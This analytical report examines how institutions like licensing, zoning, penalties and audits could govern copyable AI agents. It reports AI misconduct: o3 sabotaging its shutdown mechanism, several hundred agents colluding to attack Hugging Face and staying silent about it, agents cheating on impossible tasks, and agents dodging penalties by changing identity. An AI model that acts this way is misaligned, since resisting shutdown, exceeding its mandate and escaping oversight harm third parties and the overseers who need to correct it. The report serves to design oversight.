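Most proposals for agent IDs are about thin identity. Arbel and colleagues think thin identity will often be insufficient, because a principal may live abroad, have no money or have taken every reasonable precaution. They compare relying on it alone to a legal system that could hold Wal-Mart liable for an employee's murders but not the employee. The comparison is weak for the retailer's own agents, because the retailer can rewrite them and Wal-Mart can't rewrite its employees, but it is stronger for agents that come from outside.

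To show what a lasting unit would be, they imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and suppose that Anna gets the blame whenever either behaves badly. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to find out which twin did it. But if each twin is equally happy when either succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to whatever Betty did, and the law has to punish both. The right way to count agents therefore depends on their goals, which the retailer can partly control through how it scores the copies of the cardboard agent. Copies scored on their own savings will resemble twins who don't care about each other, while copies scored on their combined savings will resemble twins who are equally happy when either succeeds.

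There is a little evidence on how models treat their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when the prompt added that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend their self-interest to copies, although the threat of never running again may explain the increase by itself. How an agent treats its copies could also vary with its instructions, since *The Artificial Self* argues that an AI's model of itself affects its behaviour.

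### A corporation run by agents

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity instead of trying to find an agent's goals by looking inside it. People would own this "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, and agents would run it. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. A public registry would list its human owners and the information others need to check its digital signature.

The agent in charge of an A-corp would hold a master key and could issue limited keys to other agents, such as one for purchases of up to $100. Anything an agent signed with a valid key would count as the A-corp's own act. The A-corp could not escape liability by blaming a rogue agent, much as an ordinary company can be liable when nobody knows which employee caused the harm. The law could therefore treat a group of coordinated agents as one organization, however often its members changed.

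Arbel and colleagues expect agents to sort themselves into units, without the law deciding which belong together, because A-corps would keep what they earned and lose property if they caused harm. Agents need money and computing power whatever their goals, and the A-corp would own both. The agent in charge would therefore have good reason to give broad powers only to agents that shared its goals. Suppose it has been told to book a flight to Istanbul, and another copy of the same model has been told to book one to Copenhagen. It might let the other agent look up taxis to the airport, and trust it with more if that went well. An A-corp that trusted the wrong agents would lose its assets and close, so the survivors should be those whose most powerful agents have roughly the same goals.

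The article reports no test of this prediction. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation that lets readers watch language models respond to changing legal incentives, but it does not test whether A-corps would sort agents by their goals.

### An agent that splits after a breach

Suppose a box supplier trades through an A-corp. The agent in charge takes a $30,000 deposit from a retailer for boxes that don't exist, which brings the A-corp's assets to $50,000. The agent then copies itself.

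If both copies stay in the A-corp, the split makes no difference. The A-corp still owes the money, and the retailer doesn't need to know which copy is the original. This is a real advantage over a register of individual agents. If one copy leaves with nothing, the A-corp still owes the money, and the copy will have trouble buying computing power from sellers who prefer customers they can sue. (A copy that stole computing power would not have this problem.)

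The proposal works less well if the agent sets up a second A-corp for its copy and moves $45,000 there before the retailer sues. The first A-corp can then repay only $5,000. Courts can reverse transfers meant to cheat creditors, and can sometimes make owners pay if they left a company with too little money, but somebody has to notice the transfer. The registry would help if both A-corps had the same human owner; otherwise, the retailer would have to trace the money.

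Arbel and colleagues argue in a footnote that the costs of registering and funding each A-corp would discourage agents from creating too many, and point out that AT&T has not set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with customers. But a dishonest agent needs only one spare A-corp to switch identities. They list this kind of evasion among the objections they will answer, but never return to it. In practice, thick identity would still depend on thin identity, because the link to a human owner is what makes the second A-corp suspicious.

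### The price of a new identity

An offender who can abandon an identity will pay the penalty or the price of a new identity, whichever is lower. If a new identity costs c, a penalty F with probability p deters an offence that gains g only when:

p × min(F, c) > g

A fine of 100 points and a one-in-five chance of detection were enough to deter the cardboard agent from padding an order to gain 10 points. If the agent can avoid the fine by taking a new identity for 1 point, the expected penalty falls from 20 points to 0.2. Raising the fine to 1,000 points would not help. Even if every padded order were caught, the agent would still gain 10 points and lose only 1. With a one-in-five chance of detection, a new identity has to cost more than 50 points before any fine can deter the agent.

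Idowu and colleagues give an example of how easily an agent could get a new identity. After "Model A" is sanctioned, its developer changes the model's parameters by 1% and releases it as "Model A.1", with a clean reputation. They consider it an open question when a modified agent becomes a new one.

The retailer's licences make that question more awkward, because an edit to an agent's instructions is enough to require a new exam. If the retailer applied the same test to its record of breaches, changing one line would also erase the record. It needs a strict test of identity for permissions and a loose one for penalties, perhaps like this:

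| What an engineer does to an agent | Permissions | Record of breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Copies it | Cover exact copies, within one shared limit | Goes to every copy |
| Splits it | The parts divide them, and each part needs a new exam | Goes to both parts |
| Merges it with another | Only those that both agents had, after a new exam | Includes both records |
| Resets it | Continue if the agent returns to the state that passed the exam | Stays |

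Reputation scores are also vulnerable to agents that change identity. Under the formula that Ye and Steinhardt tested, an agent's first false report could cut its reputation from 2/3 to 1/3, and a new identity would restore it to 2/3. Giving newcomers a lower score would make resetting less attractive, but it would also disadvantage honest newcomers. If each new agent had to do unpaid work worth 50 points before anyone trusted it, the retailer would forgo 50,000 points to start a thousand honest agents.

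Inside the retailer, an ordinary agent shouldn't be able to reset itself. A person is more likely to be tempted to reset it, such as a buyer whose agent gets suspended a week before Christmas.

### Charging the principal or holding a deposit

The simplest remedy is to charge somebody who can't be copied. If the cost of surplus boxes comes out of the buyer's budget, restarting the agent under a new name doesn't avoid the charge. Idowu and colleagues warn that organizations may unfairly pay for behaviour they didn't program. That unfairness seems tolerable when the charge is modest, but behaviour the buyer didn't program would be a poor reason to dismiss them. Charging the principal is also harder outside the company, because people can create new companies as well as new agents. Arbel and colleagues note that many American states let people form a limited liability company without disclosing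 who owns it.

A deposit gives an agent something to lose if it abandons its identity. Suppose a supplier's agent must lodge 60 points before it can trade, and forfeits them if it is caught breaking the rules. If cheating would gain it 10 points and the chance of detection is one in five, it would lose an average of 12 points by cheating, more than it would gain. But if ten copies trade on the same deposit and all of them cheat, they gain 100 points and can lose at most 60. The deposit therefore has to grow with the number of copies. The holder should also keep the deposit until any breach would probably have been discovered, or the agent could cheat, collect its deposit and leave.

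A deposit also needs an owner. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Pearson asks what would own an agent's money, since the boundary between two AI systems is much less clear than the boundary between two people. The easiest answer is to have the principal pay. For the retailer's own agents, the deposit would have to come from the buyer's budget, because otherwise the retailer would only be moving money between its own accounts.

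### Penalizing the whole lineage

A harsher remedy is to penalize an agent's whole lineage, which includes its copies, the agent it came from and that agent's other copies. A new copy would then inherit the penalty, so an agent could not escape it by copying itself.

Miceli's *Collective Responsibility* describes group punishment as pervasive in ancient societies. It has largely given way to individual responsibility, but survives in rules such as those that make employers liable for their employees. Courts also sometimes use it when they can't tell people apart. Arbel and colleagues mention a Brazilian court that ordered both of two identical twins to pay child support, because a DNA test couldn't show which was the father and neither would admit it.

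The obvious danger is punishing the innocent. *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* (2023) describes how police arrested more than 200 people, including journalists, medics and legal observers, during protests at Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017. Prosecutors tried to hold dozens of them responsible for crimes that only a handful had committed, such as smashing shop windows.

Penalizing innocent agents matters mainly because people depend on their work. If the retailer suspended all 100,000 purchasing agents for a day whenever it caught one cheating, stores would run out of boxes through no fault of their own.

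The suspensions would also lose much of their deterrent effect, because the cardboard agent would often be suspended for other agents' offences anyway. Suppose the retailer catches an average of one offender a day, and the offences are independent. There is then a 63% chance of a suspension on any given day, even if the cardboard agent does nothing wrong. If it pads an order, with a one in five chance of detection, the chance of a suspension rises to about 71%. Padding the order therefore adds 7 percentage points to the risk instead of 20. In a lineage of ten agents with the same rate of offending per agent, it would add almost the full 20 points, so lineage penalties make more sense for small groups.

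A shared model is a poor way to define the group. As *The Pando Problem* points out, the same model can support both a helpful, polite character and a sneaky one. A better test is whether the agents coordinated, for example by sharing notes, messages or a budget. Even this test would catch some innocent agents. Penalizing every agent active on the message board during the attack on Hugging Face could have hit around 50 that didn't join in, or nearly one in ten. That error rate would be acceptable for cancelling credentials during an investigation but too high for a permanent ban.

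The economist Robin Hanson considered law among copied minds in *The Age of Em* (2016), which imagines an economy of "ems", computer emulations of human brains that people can copy. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson expects most of an em's companions to be near-identical members of its own clan or copies from other established clans.

Hanson's chapter on law, *Rules*, suggests a reason for caution about lineage penalties. Courts today restrict statistical inferences about members of groups. Hanson thinks these restrictions may partly serve to keep coalition politics out of legal decisions. Clans of copies might form even stronger coalitions than families do, so em law might need more of this protection. Lineage penalties often rely on such an inference, namely that the other copies would have done the same thing.

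### What copying makes easier

Copying also gives investigators powers that no police force has. In Hanson's world, a court could use a copy of a suspect's mind, saved just before the crime, to infer what the suspect knew and intended.

The retailer could similarly save the cardboard agent's state before each large order. If it suspected that the agent had padded an order, it could run the saved copy 100 times with the punctuality score and 100 times without it. If the agent padded the order in 60 of the runs with the score and 8 of the runs without it, that would be good evidence that the score caused the padding. If the agent padded only twice in each set, the retailer would learn little about why it padded the original order.

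Hanson also describes a police "spur", a short-lived copy that examines private data and then ends, revealing only whether it found a violation. A supplier that would never open its price files to the retailer might agree to let such an agent check for overcharging. Both sides would first have to inspect the agent to make sure it could send out only a yes or a no.

A retailer can learn about every exact copy of an agent from one exam, so a 3,000-trap exam costs the same whether the retailer runs one cardboard agent or ten thousand. But an agent with a perfect score could still fail up to about 1 in 1,000 traps. At that rate, if each of 10,000 copies met one trap a week, ten frauds would succeed every week. A weekly spending limit of $20,000 per agent would also let the 10,000 copies spend $200 million a week between them. One licence can therefore cover all the copies only if it limits both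 their number and their combined spending.

A fix can spread just as easily. If one badly worded instruction causes the padding, an engineer can change it for all ten thousand copies that day, but a bad fix would also reach all of them. A city that found a fault in its driving lessons would have to retrain drivers one by one.

All these advantages weaken as copies stop being exact:

- Instructions can give two copies opposing goals, as with the flights to Istanbul and Copenhagen, so an exam that one passes may not apply to the other.
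- Memory can undo a fix. A copy whose notes recommend large orders because they ship sooner may go on padding after the engineer corrects its instructions.
- Tools affect what a copy can do and what it sees. A re-run may give a different result because a supplier has updated its website, or because the company that rents out the model has withdrawn the old version.

The retailer can measure how quickly copies change by giving the same exam each month to a new copy and to 100 that have been running for some time. If the older copies fail more often, the retailer could make licences expire sooner or restore those copies to an earlier state. Resets make penalties easier to escape, but they also let the retailer remove something bad a copy has learned, which a city can't do for a driver.

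### A verdict on each institution

Of the city institutions, zoning works best on agents that can be copied. A gateway that keeps customer service agents out of the payment system will stop the millionth copy as reliably as the first, though any limits on use have to apply to all the copies combined. Zoning would no longer be the best of these institutions if agents often managed to start copies outside the retailer's network, where its boundaries have no effect.

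Licensing works if the licence belongs to a configuration rather than to an individual agent. This would no longer hold if the monthly exams showed that copies of one configuration had come to differ from each other as much as they differed from other configurations. The retailer would then have to examine copies individually, and could probably afford to do so only for the few with the most power.

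Copying weakens policing the most. It makes investigations easier, but a penalty attached to one agent's name has little effect if the agent can easily get a new name. The retailer should therefore charge the principal and suspend only configurations or coordinated groups. An experiment could test this by setting the same fines for all agents but charging some 1 point for a new identity and others 60. If the agents charged 1 point broke the rules no more often than the others, there would be more reason to trust individual penalties. To test whether lineage penalties deter agents, experimenters could tell half of each group that their copies would share any penalty.

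Public health surveillance depends more on rates than on identities, so the retailer can count early closures per thousand complaints without deciding how many agents it has. Copying is a bigger problem for contact tracing, because a copy can inherit a bad habit without exchanging any messages with the original. The registry therefore has to record which agent each copy came from. To test the registry, staff could plant a harmless marked note in one agent, let engineers copy that agent as usual, and then try to find every descendant using only the registry. If they missed many, the retailer could still detect an outbreak from its counts, but it couldn't rely on tracing to contain one.

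## Whether near-identical agents fail together

Cities rely on their residents behaving differently from one another. On an ordinary day most people obey the law, a few break it, and some of those who see a break-in call the police. A small police force can cope because few people break the law at the same time. The retailer's 700,000 customer service agents share one model, so a message that misleads one of them may mislead them all, including any that should have noticed and reported the problem.

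In a correlated failure, many agents fail at once because of a shared cause. Agents with the same weakness can fail in the same minute without exchanging a message, so correlated failure doesn't require contagion. Waymo's cars failed this way in San Francisco when they all applied the same rule to the same power cut.

Defenders of city methods reply that agents sharing a model still have different instructions, memories and tools, so they may behave less alike than they seem to. They add that people don't always act independently either, for example in bank runs.

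### One failure a day or a million at once

Suppose each of a million agents has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, an average of one agent would fail each day, which a small team could handle indefinitely. No agents would fail on 37% of days, and more than ten would fail on the same day about once in 270,000 years.

If the failures are perfectly correlated, almost every day passes without one, but on one day in a million every agent fails. The average is still one failure a day. One day in a million is about once in 2,700 years, but real agents probably fail more often. If each agent had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day, independent agents would produce about 1,000 failures every day, and perfectly correlated ones would all fail on the same day about every three years. If each failure is a mistaken $30 refund, the retailer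 loses either about $30,000 a day, which it can budget for, or $30 million in one day.

Correlated failures are also harder to anticipate. The retailer would know the rate of independent failures within a day, but if failures were perfectly correlated, a year without any would still be compatible with a daily risk of about 1 in 120, by the rule of three used for the licensing exam.

Adding reviewers is the usual protection, but it depends on the same assumption. If one reviewer misses 10% of bad orders, three independent reviewers would all miss only 1 in 1,000. Three reviewers that always make the same mistakes would still miss 1 in 10. For cases in between, statisticians use a formula from survey sampling:

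effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of reviewers and r is the average correlation between their errors, where r is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. With 100 reviewers and r at 0.5, the effective number is 100 / 50.5, or about two. Adding more reviewers barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r.

### How alike different models are

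Researchers call the use of one system by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalized the problem in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes their result as showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker yet leave society worse off than independent, less consistent judges would. For example, if every employer screens applicants with the same program, someone the program misjudges gets no interviews.

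Running agents on different models may not stop them from failing together, because different models may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when from different companies. Those models are now old, but the pattern suggests that better models will be more alike in their errors.

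The same researchers simulated 20 employers that each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers had chosen applicants at random. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably poor matches that any sensible employer would reject, so shared mistakes don't explain the whole difference.

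The most detailed measurement for reviewers is in Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers to 1,000 questions with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, which would be expected less than once if their errors were independent. The panel was wrong 9% of the time even when it was unanimous, and it did no better than its best member.

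Three other papers from 2026 apply the same formula. *SynthAVE* used a panel of models to check product data for online shops. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested ten models with public weights. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* measured how often copies of one model made the same forecasting errors.

| Source | Judges or forecasters | Average correlation | Effective number |
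|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 companies | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 models with public weights | about 0.2 | 3.5 |
| *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* | 10 copies of one model | 0.68 | 1.4 |

People share errors too. Kohli estimates that ten people answering the same questions have an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8, about twice that of the models. The comparison probably favours people, because Kohli took the majority view of those same people as the correct answer.

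*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that any such figure depends on which models and questions one compares and on what one would expect from independent models. If some questions are harder than others, models with nothing in common will still tend to fail on the same ones. Kohli allowed for this by grouping questions according to how much people disagreed about them, and found that difficulty explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 14% with finer groups. But a question can be easy for people and hard for every language model, so difficulty may explain more than that. Why the models fail together matters less to a retailer choosing reviewers, because a fault that no model can spot will get past all of them.

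### Copies of one model

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the strongest form of the concern about monoculture, that institutions using the same model will make perfectly correlated errors. In the forecasting figures, the correlation between runs of the same model was lower, ranging from 0.59 to 0.83 depending on the model. At the average of 0.68, any number of copies would be equivalent to at most 1.5 independent agents. A simulated market of ten copies predicted 67.6% of outcomes correctly, compared with 70.2% for one agent alone. That difference is within the margin of error, but the other nine copies evidently added little.

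The forecasters all answered the same questions, while the retailer's 700,000 service agents handle different complaints, so the service agents are not equivalent to one and a half agents. A shared weakness makes them fail together only if its trigger reaches many of them at once. A trap hidden in one customer's email would probably catch one agent, but a badly worded recall notice sent to every agent on the same morning could mislead most of them. Similarity is therefore most dangerous where agents also share a source of information, such as a notes file, a popular supplier's website or a set of instructions.

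### What happened in July

About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the unauthorized message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, which shows how a shared model and a shared source of information can combine. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it had trained the research model to be persistent and to work well with other agents, which may have made joint misconduct more likely.

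The agents shared more than their model's name. Many understood one another's terse messages immediately, and Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were the same or similar systems doing similar work. Two agents apparently thought of personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart.

The agents were also alike in not reporting the misconduct outside the group. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so or alerting people, and none of those agents tried. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it, though they didn't look for one. A few treated the message board as the proper authority and raised their concerns there.

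In a city, a very small share of conscientious witnesses would have been enough for someone to raise the alarm. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of alerting somebody, there would have been about 12 reports on average, and the chance of no reports would have been less than 1 in 100,000. Either the chance was much lower than 1% or the agents' silence had a common cause. One plausible cause is that they had no obvious way to contact people, which would be easy to fix.

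However, the agents did not all behave identically. Only a small minority of those on the hacking test used the message board, and agents that looked for ways to cheat usually did so because their task was impossible. On the board, agents with plenty of computing budget left tended to coordinate, while those that had nearly used theirs up volunteered for experiments that might wreck their own runs. These differences came largely from the agents' circumstances, since nearly all of them ran on the same model.

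Circumstances also seem to have affected a few agents' ethical decisions. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognized the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept attacking but would not interfere with running machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. Such restraint was rare. About 50 agents on the board did not quickly join the attack, but some may have been busy with other work rather than refusing.

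We can't tell from the incident how much of the uniformity came from the model and how much from imitation. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Agents running on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, so having two models did not prevent the attack. That is weak evidence against using several models, because the same company made both and ran GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards. On 19 July, agents running on another OpenAI model used material the earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access, so replacing a model does little good if the new model can access the same files.

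The investigators faced a version of the reviewer problem themselves, because the AI agents that did most of their reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The warnings that exposed the attack came from other sources. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the 19th, and staff connected the two on the 20th.

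### Using several models

The retailer could split its purchasing work evenly between two models, so that a flaw affecting only one of them would stop 50,000 agents instead of 100,000. But if the better model mishandles 1% of orders and the other mishandles 2%, the split raises the average error rate from 1% to 1.5%. The retailer would accept 50% more errors every day to limit the damage from a rare disaster. An attacker could also look for weaknesses in two models instead of one, and each model would need its own licensing exam and fixes.

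It is unclear how much independence a second model would provide. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so using different families would raise the limit on the effective number from 1.9 to 2.9. Kohli found a much smaller difference, with correlations of 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and each of the three most similar pairs consisted of models from different companies. The retailer should therefore choose models by testing which errors they share, not by brand. *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites earlier research in which equally accurate models disagreed about individual cases, so a more independent model need not be less accurate.

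A second model is probably most useful as a reviewer. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, because they marked a wrong answer as right when they would have given it themselves. The panel of judges in *SynthAVE* still beat every individual judge, although Kohli's panel did not. For the purchasing work, the retailer could give 95% of orders to the better model and 5% to the other. That would raise the error rate only from 1% to 1.05%, and staff would have a replacement they knew how to run.

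### Varying what agents are told

Rewriting the instructions is easier than adding a model, but it seems to do very little to reduce shared errors. When Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the possible answers or made the models' output more random, the effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, changing the prompt style also left shared errors in place.

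Extreme enough instructions can make agents disagree. In the forecasting study, agents told to bet against the truth made errors that correlated negatively with those of honest agents, at −0.33. But these agents were wrong on purpose, which makes them useless as reviewers.

Giving reviewers different evidence is more promising. Two reviewers that read the same order will tend to miss the same problem, even if their instructions differ. If one of them sees only how many boxes are in the warehouse, a persuasive justification in the order can't mislead it. The incident supports this indirectly, since the agents' circumstances affected their behavior even though most of them shared a model. The disadvantage is that each reviewer sees less of the case, so somebody has to reconcile their conclusions.

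Some checks don't need a language model. A persuasive message can't affect a rule that blocks payments to unapproved accounts, because the rule doesn't process the message. The rule will have faults, but they are unlikely to match the agents' faults. If zoning gateways run on ordinary code, zoning therefore has an advantage over any police force whose informants, investigators and judges all share a model with the suspects.

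### Human reporters

People cost far more than agents and can read only a tiny fraction of what agents produce, but they don't need to read much to detect a failure that affects many agents. Suppose a shared fault spoils 10% of a day's orders. A person who checks 50 orders at random has a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one bad order, whether the retailer placed a thousand orders that day or a million. At five minutes an order, this takes about four hours. The same sample would nearly always miss a fault that affected one order in 100,000, so the retailer still needs automated checks for rare problems.

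Having a person review a sample of orders assumes that the person can recognize a bad one. An expert buyer might not notice a subtle change in a contract, and people who see the same reassuring summary may all make the same mistake. The sample should therefore come from the original records, and reviewers should form their own judgment before they see any agent's opinion.

Customers and suppliers can also report problems, even though they aren't employees. A customer still waiting for a replacement kettle knows that the complaint is unresolved, even if it has been logged as resolved. But if these reports go first to a customer service agent that shares the fault, they may never reach a person. Agents also need a way to report problems directly to a person, and instructions that make reporting part of their task. Some reports from both groups will be mistaken or malicious, so someone will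 have to sort through them.

### Measuring shared failure

The retailer can start with its own records of daily failures. If 700,000 service agents each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day, and they fail independently, the daily count should average 700 and usually stay within about 50 of that. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the count varies, would be 26. If the actual standard deviation were 260, the variance would be 100 times what independence predicts. This ratio is the denominator of the formula for reviewers, so 1 + (n − 1)r = 100. With n = 700,000, r is about 0.00014.

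A correlation this small makes the daily count ten times as variable in a population of 700,000, though it would hardly matter to a panel of nine judges. The retailer would first have to allow for ordinary causes such as busy days and difficult products, which is Jo's point about choosing a baseline. Records of normal days also can't show a weakness that nothing has triggered yet.

Deliberate tests could look for those weaknesses. Staff could plant the same set of faults in simulated work and give them to four groups of agents:

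- the same model with the same information
- the same model with different information
- different models with the same information
- different models with different information

For each pair of agents, a retailer could record how often the second missed a fault that the first had missed, and compare this with how often agents generally missed faults of similar difficulty. If changing the agents' information reduced shared misses more than changing the model did, the retailer could keep its best model and spend the money on separate sources of evidence. A group of people should take the same test for comparison, because people aren't perfectly independent either, and city institutions need only enough variety to work.

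A second experiment would test whether at least one agent in a group reports a harmful plan. Researchers would first show the plan to single agents in a closed environment, with an easy way to alert a person, and count how many did so. Then they would show it to groups of 100 agents that could talk to one another. If 5% of agents report the plan when alone, and agents decide independently, at least one should report it in 99.4% of groups. If only about 5% of groups produce a report, having 100 agents makes a report no more likely than having one. Repeating the test in groups that can't communicate would show whether the shared model or pressure from other agents caused the low reporting rate. Adding a few agents that run on another company's model would show whether a minority of outsiders is enough to get the plan reported.

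## Whether enforcement can keep up with machine speed

A restaurant that fails an inspection may wait weeks for a hearing, but it can serve only a limited number of bad meals in that time. An AI agent can do much more before anyone checks it. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and its security company, Mandiant. A financial company's agent, which nobody had attacked, hit a corrupted entry in an accounting ledger and kept trying to correct it. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 paid requests to other software, over four a second, at a cost of about $50,000.

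Critics of city methods think cases like this prove that enforcement can't keep up. Permits, inspections and hearings take days or months, while agents act in seconds and an engineer can start thousands more within the hour. Analyst firm Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* dismisses quarterly reviews and recommends policy written as code that runs alongside the agents. Defenders reply that software can do much of a city's enforcement too, and that agents are easier than people to stop and examine.

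### What reviewers can see

If each of the retailer's million agents takes one action a minute, such as opening a record or sending a message, together they take 1.44 billion actions a day. Reviewing 0.01% of those would take 288 people, each checking 500 actions per shift, or about one a minute. If 1,000 of the day's actions are harmful and the reviewers choose their 144,000 checks at random, they have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one harmful action. For a 95% chance, the retailer would need about 8,600 reviewers.

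The same sample measures common problems well. If 1% of actions contain a mistake, the 288 reviewers will find about 1,440 mistakes, enough to place the true rate between roughly 0.95% and 1.05%. If only 1,000 actions in 1.44 billion are harmful, however, the sample will contain an average of 0.1 harmful actions.

Risk-based sampling improves those odds by putting most of the checks where harm is likely. Suppose a program flags the riskiest 0.1% of actions, such as payments to new accounts, and these 1.44 million actions include 600 of the 1,000 harmful ones. The 288 reviewers could check a tenth of the flagged actions and should find about 60 harmful ones. But they would never see the 400 harmful actions that weren't flagged, and an agent that learned which actions get flagged could avoid them. Some checks should therefore remain random.

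Even in the risky group, only one action in 2,400 is harmful, so each reviewer would find one about once a working week. Few people stay alert when harmful actions are that rare. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a program that refers 500 actions a day to a human reviewer leads to worse outcomes than one that refers five, because tired reviewers approve almost anything. Reviewers also disagree about what is risky. When they labelled 125 agent actions, their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The retailer could plant known bad actions among the checks to learn how many its reviewers miss.

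Much of this rests on little evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nearly all research on human oversight predates agents that work for long periods, and that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about reviewing an AI's suggestions apply to reviewing its actions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no literature on how to extend human oversight to very large volumes of AI output.

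### Making the act impossible

A payment gateway can check every order because software can compare an account number with an approved list almost instantly. If the retailer can define a forbidden act precisely, blocking it this way is the best way for enforcement to keep up with machine speed.

Automated enforcement fails when nobody foresaw the act. The accounting agent had permission to read and change the billing databases, and no rule limited how often it could try. Bad rules also take effect at machine speed. A city inspector can use some discretion in an absurd case, but a gateway whose rule wrongly blocks emergency orders will refuse every one until somebody changes the rule.

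*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) makes more provision for unexpected events. Agents do routine work freely within declared limits, and software blocks listed actions until a person approves them. The coordinating program can also call for a review when costs mount or behaviour looks unusual. That might have caught the accounting agent if someone had set a cost threshold beforehand.

A rule can also delay an action without forbidding it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the market action that follows, so that others can respond. The retailer could hold its first payment to any new supplier for a day while still refunding broken kettles at once. The delay would help only if someone used the day to check the supplier.

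### Thirteen minutes in May 2010

A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that halts activity when a measured quantity crosses a limit. It can work before anyone understands what has gone wrong. Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers since 1988.

The best-known test came on 6 May 2010. At 2:32 p.m., an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to the official report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues), the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It therefore sold faster when trading was busier. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the waiting orders from buyers had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. Duffy (2010), who chaired the futures exchange's parent company, told the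 Senate that the price then fell 12.75 points in about half a second.

The exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover.

But the pause applied only to the futures, and many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% higher or lower than at 2:40. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares of the consulting firm Accenture, but orders moved to other exchanges. Less than two minutes later, Accenture shares traded at one cent, according to CME Group.

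A rule for halting the whole stock market already existed, but it required a fall of 10%, and the market fell about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have triggered a halt, because that threshold did not apply after 2:30 p.m. *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), from the SEC, the American stock market regulator, describes the rules that replaced it in 2012. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 before 3:25 p.m. now stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends the trading day.

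The five-second pause came long before anyone could explain the crash. Government staff published preliminary findings after 12 days and a joint report on 1 October, almost five months after the crash (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*).

### Whether halts calm markets

The new rules were first triggered in March 2020, when the pandemic set off the 7% halt four times in ten days. On 16 March the halt came one second after the market opened. All of the more than 9,000 stocks stopped trading promptly each time, although exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 options trades that still went through.

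The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by exchanges with advice from trading firms, concluded that the halts had calmed the market. The SEC agreed that the halts had worked mechanically and done no apparent harm, but found the evidence of calming inconclusive. Three of them came within six minutes of the opening, so there was little earlier trading to compare with, and prices usually settle down after the opening anyway. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices became more volatile just after trading resumed, but that the halts encouraged people to buy the stocks that had fallen furthest.

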